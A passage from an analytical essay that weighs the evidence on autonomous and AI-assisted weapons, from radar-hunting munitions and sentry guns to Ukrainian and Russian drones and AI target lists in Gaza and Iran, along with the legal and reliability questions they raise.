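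Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, citing the security situation near Russia. Ukraine has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't allow suspension. The campaign's researchers found that Ukraine had used antipersonnel mines. Russia never joined and has used them widely in its invasion. The treaty still has 162 member countries, and ABC News reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined.

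These departures explain very little of the 2025 casualty figure. They are better evidence of what leads governments to permit automatic fire. The five governments had come to fear an invasion more, and so put more value on stopping enemy soldiers. No sensor had improved, and no new source of data had made mines more discriminating. That favours the rival theory, that armed forces automate under pressure, over Lindsay's claim as it applies to permission. A defender of Lindsay could reply that these countries have orderly armies that can map and fence a minefield, and that their leaders were counting on this. The 1996 protocol still binds all five, so if they lay mines, their record will show how much marking and expiry dates achieve without a ban.

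### Munitions that hunt radars

The Harpy, an Israeli munition, has a much narrower trigger than a landmine. It flies to a chosen area, circles for up to nine hours and dives on a radar that is transmitting. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the Harpy's buyers.

Before launching a Harpy, users choose the search area and the radar frequencies that count as targets. Preset rules can rank the targets if several radars are on. If a radar switches off during the dive, the Harpy can break off and go back to circling. People decide to attack any matching radar in the area during the flight, but the munition selects which one. IAI, the manufacturer, calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" in its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) and also advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is.

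A radar-seeking munition is unlikely to mistake a passer-by for a radar. As the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out in an article reprinted by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a child walking down the street won't have a powerful radar in a backpack. The bigger problem is the risk to people and buildings near the target. The original Harpy has no camera, so it can't detect that a lorry carrying a radar has parked beside a clinic after the launch, because the radar's signal stays the same. The laws of war require attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The Harpy measures nothing that bears on that harm, so an officer has to estimate it beforehand for every place where a radar might appear. This is feasible over open desert but close to guesswork over a city.

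It is unclear how often anyone has relied on this automatic mode in combat. IAI's brochure mentions success in combat but names no battle, and Bode and Watts could not verify when users had chosen autonomous operation. SIPRI found in 2017 that only four circling munitions in service, all Israeli, could search for and attack targets entirely by themselves. Three also had a mode with a human operator, and users seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Azerbaijan used the Harop, a camera-equipped relative of the Harpy, against Armenian forces in 2016. Operators reportedly controlled those attacks, which hit targets including artillery and a bus full of volunteers.

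If those reports are right, armed forces allowed automatic fire for a narrow label and kept a person involved for broader ones, as Lindsay would predict. The United States, Britain and Germany also began developing several rival munitions that could choose their own targets, then cancelled them, which suggests the same pattern. Cost and technical trouble were part of the reason, but SIPRI also cites controversy over autonomous targeting and reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it couldn't control at all times.

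Britain's Brimstone missile can search an area assigned by the launching crew, using radar to find armoured vehicles and reportedly rejecting cars and buses. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan reportedly required a person to identify each target, which ruled out using this existing capability. The Royal Air Force adopted a version that could also follow a laser held on the target.

### Sentry guns

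A sentry gun is a fixed turret that uses cameras to watch a border or a base. SIPRI identified three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. All three detect people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't tell a soldier from a civilian. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender.

The Super aEgis II is the clearest case of buyers refusing automatic fire when a company offered it. Its maker, DODAAM, originally intended the gun to detect a person, issue a spoken warning and fire without an operator. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes: one in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to fire, one in which an operator supervises, and one with no supervision. According to the company, every customer chose the mode that requires a password.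 That claim dates from 2015, and a manufacturer has good reason to make it, but there is no well-documented case of any of these guns firing on a person automatically.

Sources disagree about whether South Korea deployed robotic sentries on its border with North Korea. The Week's *The mechanized future of warfare* says they have been there since 2006 and can fire by themselves, though South Korea left the decision to a person. SIPRI writes that nobody ever deployed them in the demilitarised zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. The prohibition is weaker evidence than it seems, since both Koreas have kept armed guard posts in the zone, and SIPRI's own notes cite a 2010 *Stars and Stripes* article headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". SIPRI also reports that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, while TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons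 in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) says it could fire by itself, but the sources agree that a person had to authorise each shot.

South Korea has also kept hundreds of thousands of landmines in and near the same zone. A pressure plate can set off a mine without a person's approval, but the sentry gun needed approval to fire, even though its cameras and microphone made it better at classifying targets. One likely reason is that the gun's users can easily take a second look before firing, which is impossible with a buried mine. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, and someone on foot needs more than half an hour to cover that distance.

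Israel provides a cleaner comparison because the same army used two systems in the same theatre, so differences between institutions can't explain much of the contrast between them. On the Gaza border, soldiers decided whether the Sentry Tech fired. In Gaza in 2014, Israeli tanks carried Trophy, which detects incoming rockets and shoots at them. All 17 protection systems of this kind that SIPRI examined engage targets without human approval, because a rocket arrives too fast for anyone to give it. Speed explains a good deal of the contrast, and so does the target, since Trophy aims at rockets and the Sentry Tech aims at people.

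### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Bode and Watts (2023) report that 14 of the 24 newer circling munitions they examined had target profiles for people, and that manufacturers advertised 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas. The best known of these munitions is the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and flies for about half an hour.

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had hunted people by itself.

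The panel's text, which Rešlová reproduces, describes how the weapons had been programmed but doesn't establish whether any particular attack took place without an operator. It lists the Kargu-2 together with larger drones and other munitions, in a battle that also involved howitzers and rockets, so nobody can trace a given death to it. Some journalists applied the phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but it directly follows a mention of his anti-aircraft missile systems and may refer to those.

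A drone's ability to attack without a radio link also doesn't prove that it couples automatic classification to lethal action. In a 2018 promotional video, the manufacturer, STM, advertised an autonomous "fire-and-forget" attack after the user had entered the target's coordinates. A drone used this way would need no connection during its attack, but a person would have chosen where it struck.

STM's denials don't settle the matter either. Before the panel's report, the company advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and showed the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck. Afterwards it said autonomy was only for navigation and an operator had to press a button before any attack. Bode and Watts think STM changed its marketing but probably not the drone. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the allegation, saying the Turkish military had a clear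 procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But a Turkish military procedure is little evidence of what Libyan forces did. Kallenborn, who thinks the panel strongly implied autonomous use, concedes that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself would look exactly like one under manual control. No public evidence shows which mode the users chose.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues that asking who made the final decision distracts from whether the attack was lawful. He thinks commanders could avoid nearly all the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians by using such drones only where no civilians are present. This wouldn't protect wounded or surrendering fighters, who are likely to be among retreating troops. Nasu warns that knowingly using a weapon that can't spare them may amount to ordering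 that there be no survivors, which the laws of war forbid.

His remedy, like a fence around a minefield, is to keep civilians out of the area where the weapon operates. This suits a drone better than a mine, because a commander may be able to keep civilians off a stretch of desert road for the half hour that a Kargu-2 can fly, while a minefield has to stay empty until somebody clears it. In Syria, people returned home before the mines had been cleared.

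## Attack drones in the war in Ukraine

The evidence that drones have selected their own targets is somewhat stronger for Ukraine than for Libya. A Ukrainian drone maker has described one such attack by his own side, and investigators have taken apart Russian drones that they believe carried out others. In nearly all drone strikes in the war, however, a person still picks the target, though software increasingly flies the final approach.

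### Why both armies wanted image recognition

Most attack drones in this war are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video and crashes into the target. Soldiers call them FPVs, for "first-person view". The pilot depends on a radio link, which a jammer can break by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, March 2025) describes portable Russian jammers that protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jamming also often interferes with its own drones.

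Besides jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal between pilot and drone, often just as the drone drops towards its target. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A lorry moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the lorry was.

Pilots told CSIS that missions with cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones typically succeeded 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50% of the time. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team, came home in early 2025 "a bit disillusioned" (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). He complained that the drones were highly susceptible to jamming.

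Image recognition software on a drone can follow the target in the camera picture without a radio link, which makes it attractive when links are jammed. According to Stepanenko, both armies have been working on this since at least mid-2023. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 that year, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated their own drones with it in March 2024. Another way to avoid jamming is to steer the drone through an optical fibre that unreels behind it. The fibre can't be jammed, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

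Both armies also had reasons to use fewer pilots. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* describes a Russian unit, Rubicon, whose task is to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators. Ukraine responded by moving pilots further back and, eventually, by making drones that need less piloting. Software that takes over for the last few hundred metres solves much of the jamming problem, but a pilot still has to fly the drone close to the target and select it.

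### How last-stage guidance works

Last-stage guidance starts only after a pilot has flown the drone to the area, searched the video and decided what to attack. One widely used system, the VGI-9, has a setting that holds the drone's height, speed and direction if jamming interrupts the flight to the area. After visually confirming a target, the pilot locks the system onto it, and the software flies the drone into it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link to the drone works, but the attack continues even if the link fails.

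CSIS watched a demonstration of a similar module, which costs about $50 to $100 and is made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. When the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch, a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck's movement while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

Tracking a target is much easier than classifying it. The software has to find the same object in each new video frame, which it could do without a label for the object. If the pilot has mistaken an ambulance for an army lorry, even a perfect tracker will guide the drone to the ambulance.

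Some drone modules also classify targets. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells one that automatically detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and other targets, and can lock on from a kilometre away. A pilot who uses it for guidance still makes the decision, but the software has begun to influence it. In Мартищенко's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив»*, one enthusiast explains that the pilot might not even see a target that the AI has already marked with a square from a kilometre away. A pilot who can't see the target is approving the software's label, much like a Patriot operator looking at an icon.

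A drone that can detect targets, lock on and finish the approach would attack automatically if detection triggered the lock without waiting for the pilot. ZIR told CSIS that it was working on a system that would fly, detect and attack independently. The Fourth Law hoped that, once it had combined last-stage guidance with automatic targeting and automatic bomb release, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

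### Where the 70 to 80% figure comes from

CSIS reported that autonomous navigation, including last-stage guidance, raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that they were right. The report gives no count of missions and describes no trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software.

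Agreement among several organisations is some evidence for the estimate, especially as soldiers have little reason to overstate how well a product works when it fails them. But some of the interviewees sell these systems, and people in a close-knit industry may all be repeating the same estimate. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" instead of at an exact point. If they counted a near miss as a success for the new drones but not for the old ones, part of the reported improvement would come from the looser definition of success.

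The report's figures are mostly consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p drones on average. That is 5 to 10 drones at the old rates and about 1.3 or 1.4 at the new ones, which matches the report's statement that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. The report also says strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed", which is harder to reconcile with the figures because going from 10% to 70% is a sevenfold rise. The best pilots already succeeded 30 to 50% of the time, so their success rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The software probably helps novices most, and CSIS says they can learn to use it in a day or less.

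The 70 to 80% figure also calls for caution because sources disagree about the range at which drones can recognise targets. CSIS reported an average of one kilometre in combat, but two months later the manufacturer Stepanenko cited said that the cameras on small drones couldn't do it at 500 metres. Both may have been right about the equipment they were describing, but in that case the 70 to 80% figure applies to the better systems and not to the average drone of early 2025.

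Better evidence came in September 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, tested seven makers' modules in the same scenario. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

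If a maker's drones hit with probability p, the chance of at least two hits in three is 3p² − 2p³. At the old hit rate of 15%, each maker would pass about 6% of the time, so six passes out of seven would be almost impossible. At 75%, each would pass about 84% of the time, and an average of 5.9 of the seven would pass. The result is therefore what one would expect if the interviewees' figures were about right. It doesn't show much about any one maker, because a maker whose drones hit only half the time would also pass half the time. The published criteria also don't mention jamming, smoke, camouflage or enemy fire, so results in battle are probably worse.

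The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. This shows that the technology has spread, but not that it has become more accurate, since flying ten times as many of these drones would produce the same increase. Axe dates large-scale use on short-range FPVs to 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones to 2026. Since the spring, Ukraine has used middle-strike drones against Russian supply convoys in a zone that reaches about 150 miles from the front.

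### A hit is not the same as a correct choice

A hit rate is the share of drones that reach what they were aimed at, whether or not it was a proper target. Suppose pilots launch 200 drones and misidentify the target in 20 cases. With a hit rate of 15%, they hit 27 real targets and 3 wrong ones. With a hit rate of 75%, they hit 135 and 15. One hit in ten is wrong either way, but better guidance produces five times as many wrong hits from the same number of launches. If a commander then launches fewer drones because each is more effective, that would cancel some of the increase.

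Ukraine's September trial tested whether drones could hit a target. The published criteria describe one kind of target and no harmless vehicles that the drones had to avoid, so a module that locked onto any wheeled vehicle could have passed. Such a test is acceptable for last-stage guidance, where the pilot chooses the target, but it would be a poor way to qualify a weapon that chooses its own targets.

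Decoys raise the same issue, because a drone can guide itself accurately into the wrong object. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns. CSIS says that developers keep retraining their software on recent footage partly for this reason, which depends on having labelled combat data. In October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* was still discussing whether dummy targets could mislead AI guidance.

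### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test in which software alone chose the targets. It took place two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), a Ukrainian unit sent out ten quadcopters in what their makers called "Terminator mode". The drones flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front line and then searched for targets, with no link to an operator and no video sent back.

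Afterwards soldiers flew piloted drones over the area. They found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this account is accurate, classification was fully coupled to lethal action, since people chose the area and time of the attack but not the soldiers or the truck as targets. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the area would be dead, which suggests that the classifier had to detect little more than the presence of a person or vehicle. Nearly all the discrimination between soldiers and civilians came from the choice of area, as it does with a minefield. A high proportion of the people on a contested stretch of front are soldiers, but some residents had stayed in Chasiv Yar, and nothing in the account suggests that the drones could have told them apart from troops.

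The account has clear weaknesses. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* adds that his current company, Aero Center, took no part, though he claims first-hand knowledge of the project. He also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. In the account's favor, he was describing something that Ukraine's stated rules forbid, and he made the results sound modest.

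The piloted drones could show that two people were dead and a truck was wrecked, but not that the autonomous drones were responsible, because artillery and other drones were also killing people on that front line. They also couldn't show whether the soldiers were wounded or trying to surrender when the autonomous drones found them. Ten autonomous drones went out, and if each successful one hit a separate target, seven achieved nothing that anyone has reported. Nobody has said what those seven attacked or where they came down.

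Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine never used the system more widely. One academic consulted by New Scientist inferred that the test had shown that keeping people involved works better militarily. Three hits from ten would be well below what last-stage guidance reportedly achieves. But the unit may equally have stopped for legal reasons, or because ten unmonitored drones endangered its own side.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

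On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew into Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, towards a gas station. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The fullest account is by the New York Times correspondent Kramer (2026), who interviewed Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

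They believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and that onboard software was to select the exact point of attack on approach. The most likely target was the propane tanks, since Russian developers had trained the software to recognise such tanks. Bondar, the CSIS analyst, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

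The case rests on several findings, some much stronger than others.

Investigators found no antennas on the drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, adds that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio, but the drone, like the Kargu-2, could still have been flying to preset coordinates.

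They also found a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Bondar called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. On its own it is weaker than that. CSIS's own report describes the same computer on German-made reconnaissance drones that Ukraine uses to look for targets, and The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile in August. The computer makes automatic target selection possible, but it can also do navigation alone. (How it reached Russia, where Nvidia doesn't sell it, is a matter of export controls.)

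The computer's contents are more informative. They were not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course. They say they could also read code that listed the types of object the drone should recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A weapon that only flew to coordinates would not need such a list. This is the best evidence that classification was linked to automatic attack, but it comes entirely from officials of a country at war with the drone's owner, and those officials have not published the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the city, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in Kramer's article.

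Even if the investigators are right about everything, the software was left less to decide here than near Bakhmut, because it only picked an object within a gas station that a person had chosen. Arguably, the operator had already selected the target and the software only chose an aiming point, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. That argument fails if the drone would have attacked a propane tank elsewhere along its route, because then the operator had not really selected the gas station.

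### Which error killed three people

According to The Insider, the drone that caused these deaths failed to get round a building near the gas station and exploded short of its target. This was a failure of navigation, and the evidence doesn't suggest that the drone chose the wrong target. If it was heading for the propane tanks, its classifier may have worked as its designers intended. A drone flying to fixed coordinates, or one flown by a careless pilot, could have hit the same building.

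The two kinds of error may have interacted. If the software picked out a tank late and turned the drone sharply towards it, that choice of target would have put the building in the drone's path. Only a record of the drone's flight and its software's detections could show whether this happened, and no such record is public.

The operators' decision to send a bomb to a gas station in a city, probably to hit its propane tanks, matters more than either error. Had the navigation worked, the bomb would have exploded at the tanks instead of the wall, and there is no reason to think fewer people would have died. Local commanders told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at gas station pumps and tanks and at military recruitment centres, and it is unclear why. A recruitment centre is arguably a military target, but an ordinary gas station is one only if it is supplying the military, which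 a picture of its tanks can't show.

Some experts argue that armies should be required to put AI on their weapons, because a drone that can identify its target before striking is safer than a shell that lands wherever it was aimed. That may be right for a drone trained to find tanks or guns, but at Zaporizhzhia better recognition would only have made it easier to find a civilian object reliably.

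Having no operator still removed one possible safeguard. Bubynets was running away when the drone came down, and a pilot watching the video might have seen her and turned aside, although a Russian pilot under orders to hit a gas station might not have done so.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea and its policy

Ukraine has carried out tests of its own. Mykhailo Fedorov described them in an interview on 30 July 2026, soon after President Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister. He said that a drone that chooses targets autonomously, with no radio connection to a pilot, had taken part in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not gone into mass production (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Fedorov had overseen procurement until that month, so he was in a position to know, and he also named this weapon among the projects he might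 join in the private sector. He didn't say what the drones attacked or how often they chose targets correctly. Meduza reports no known deaths from the tests.

*The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in the Straits Times, describes Ukrainian strikes in June on supply routes to Crimea, made with a drone called the Hornet, as happening "without human intervention". Axe describes AI as helping Ukraine's middle-strike drones, including the Hornet, with the final approach. An observer on the ground could not tell this from a strike with no human involvement. The June strikes more likely used last-stage guidance than automatic classification linked to automatic attack, since the defence ministry says people decide on each strike and the article gives no evidence about who chose the targets. The difference matters on supply roads because army and civilian vans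 can have the same shape, and a classifier could confuse them.

Sources differ on what Ukraine's policy forbids. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, while Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception. The Tom's Hardware description is closer to actual practice, because a literal ban on AI in the final stage would outlaw the last-stage guidance that the ministry is buying in bulk. A ban limited to targeting humans would also allow the Crimea tests, provided that the drones hunted for equipment and not people. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law did not define autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to say exactly what is banned.

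The ministry's public assurance is similarly imprecise. Its English text says that a human "makes the decision to carry out a strike", but LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports the same statement as saying that a human decides to use the AI. What reportedly happened near Bakhmut is inconsistent with the first wording but not the second, since a human certainly decided to launch those ten drones. Soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) say that people still decide whether to attack. But officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that the government was already talking to companies about loosening the rules.

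| | Who chose the place | Who or what chose the object | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-stage guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Interviews and a government trial |
| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Ukrainian unit | Software | One man who was not present |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Russian operators | Probably software | Wreckage that Ukraine examined |
| Crimea, by July 2026 | Not public | Software | A former minister |

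### How common coupling is

Nobody outside the two armies knows how many drones have selected their own targets. The public cases are ten drones near Bakhmut, an unknown number in Crimea, and waves of Molniyas that Russia has been testing on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. By comparison, a Pentagon official expects Ukraine to build 6 to 7 million small FPVs in 2026, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026). If Ukraine had secretly used 5,000 drones with full coupling this year, they would be less than 0.1% of that output.

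Last-stage guidance is far more common. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By September 2026 its forces were using more than 70 types of AI-based system to attack targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones.

The estimate for coupling could be badly wrong, because armies can keep such tests secret for a long time. The Bakhmut test, if it happened, took place months before CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". Fedorov welcomes much the same prospect and calls drones that attack independently the next stage of the war.

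### Coupling with very little behind it

If Lindsay's claim is about what armies can build, these cases count against it, because linking automatic classification to lethal action required very little. The Ukrainian unit needed ten quadcopters and a stretch of front. The Russian developers used a computer that students buy, and a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that they had trained the software in virtual reality, so they may not have needed much battlefield footage. Neither side has published a test of whether its software could distinguish targets from non-targets.

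The claim that good data and clear rules lead governments to permit automatic fire holds up a little better. Ukraine has large collections of combat footage and a stated rule against autonomous attacks on people, and it has apparently used automatic fire only in small tests. Russia has used it in a city full of civilians. If the claim were right, one might have expected Ukraine to go further than Russia. Lindsay could answer that Russia's judgment was settled too, because its commanders didn't much mind what they hit. That fits his point about lax rules in Gaza, but it reduces the "suitable institution" to little more than indifference about targets.

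Jamming accounts well for the spread of last-stage guidance, but much less well for which side lets drones choose their own targets. Both armies face jamming, and both can counter it with last-stage guidance, which leaves the choice of target with a pilot. Letting the drone choose makes sense when the link fails before anyone can see the target, or when an army would rather not risk or train pilots. Ukraine has strong reasons of both kinds and has still mostly held back.

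These cases leave Lindsay's argument about reliability largely untested. Nobody has published how many objects the software examined, how many it labelled correctly or how many attacks went wrong, so there is no error rate to compare with the quality of the institutions involved. After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators could question the crews and publish their findings. Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible for it.

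A drone that sends nothing back before it explodes also gives its designers no way to learn what it mistook for a target, unless somebody films it from another aircraft. Ukrainian investigators hold the surviving evidence from the drone that hit the wall in Zaporizhzhia, and they have no reason to tell its designers what went wrong.

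## Machine-made target lists and quick human approval

Armies also use classifiers to draw up lists of targets, which people approve before anyone attacks. This approval formally keeps the attack from being automatic, but a person who approves nearly every proposed target within seconds adds little to the classifier's label. The process can then work much like automatic fire, even when a piloted aircraft drops the bomb hours later. The best-documented cases are Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023 and the American strikes on Iran from February 2026.

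### How Lavender and the Gospel propose targets

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which someone can become a target. Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, engineers supply surveillance records of people they already believe to be militants, along with a much larger set of unlabelled records, and the software searches the larger set for people who resemble the first group. Belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant can reportedly raise a score, and so can changing phones or addresses often. Civilians also change phones and addresses more often in a war, when they flee their homes and share phones.

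The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, it uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, about 730 times the earlier rate. In November 2023 the Israeli military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

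A third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people on the list and alerts an officer when a listed person enters a particular place, often the family home.

### What officers described and what the military denied

Most of the well-known figures come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that the AI Incident Database reprints. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, they said, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He still needed a separate estimate of how many civilians the strike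 would kill.

The Post, which spoke to more than a dozen people, found that vetting times varied more, from three minutes to five hours per proposal. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. At the start of the war, the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction fell from two to one, and some soldiers attacked people with no corroboration. So 20 seconds was not the norm for every target, but both investigations describe the same loosening of checks.

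Abraham's sources don't entirely agree about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks in. No public count shows how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The claim about prediction is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". An article in the AI Incident Database notes that the military had also acknowledged using automatic tools to produce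 targets quickly.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, thinks the military is describing how the process should run, while the officers are describing how it ran under pressure. If so, the military's claim about independent examination could be true of the written rules even if officers skipped the work.

Human Rights Watch has since established that the military has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not document when officers used any of these systems or how much other intelligence they consulted. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe interviewing 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for a documentary, and say that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film presents part of the targeting chain as the whole, since intelligence and damage estimates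 were inputs to decisions that others made. This is a reasonable caution about any one witness, who may not know what a commander later rejected, but it doesn't address the testimony of officers who say they authorised strikes themselves. The 10% error rate and the 20 seconds still rest on anonymous testimony, because the military has not released Lavender's records.

### What a 10% error rate leaves out

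If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people who were not militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so mislabeling only about one in 600 non-militants would produce that many errors.

The true figure may well be higher, because the sample tested the list at one setting and officers moved the threshold. One of Abraham's sources said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another said the training data had included civil defence workers, so the software could correctly apply the label it had learned and still mark a civilian. Lavender also identified people partly through their phones. If a militant gave his phone to his brother, a strike could kill the brother because of a score that was correct for the militant.

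The formula for the firing threshold justifies accepting 90% accuracy only if a wrong killing is at most nine times as bad as a correct one is good, and it leaves out everyone else in the building. Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks, though the limit changed. Ten such strikes would hit about one wrongly identified man and could kill up to 150 or 200 other civilians within the rules. A perfect classifier would have prevented only a small part of the harm the rules allowed. This is good evidence for Lindsay's view that lax rules mattered more in Gaza than misplaced trust in computers.

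### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one map, and that it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. Analysts can also use Anthropic's Claude to question the data in ordinary language. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over Claude's permitted uses.

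Maven suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which summarises reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian. Maven also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. A reviewer might take that assessment as a second opinion, but if it relies on the same records as the target proposal, an error in those records can make both wrong.

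Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reports. He also said AI tools could do work in seconds that once took hours or days. His remarks don't show how long a person spent on each decision.

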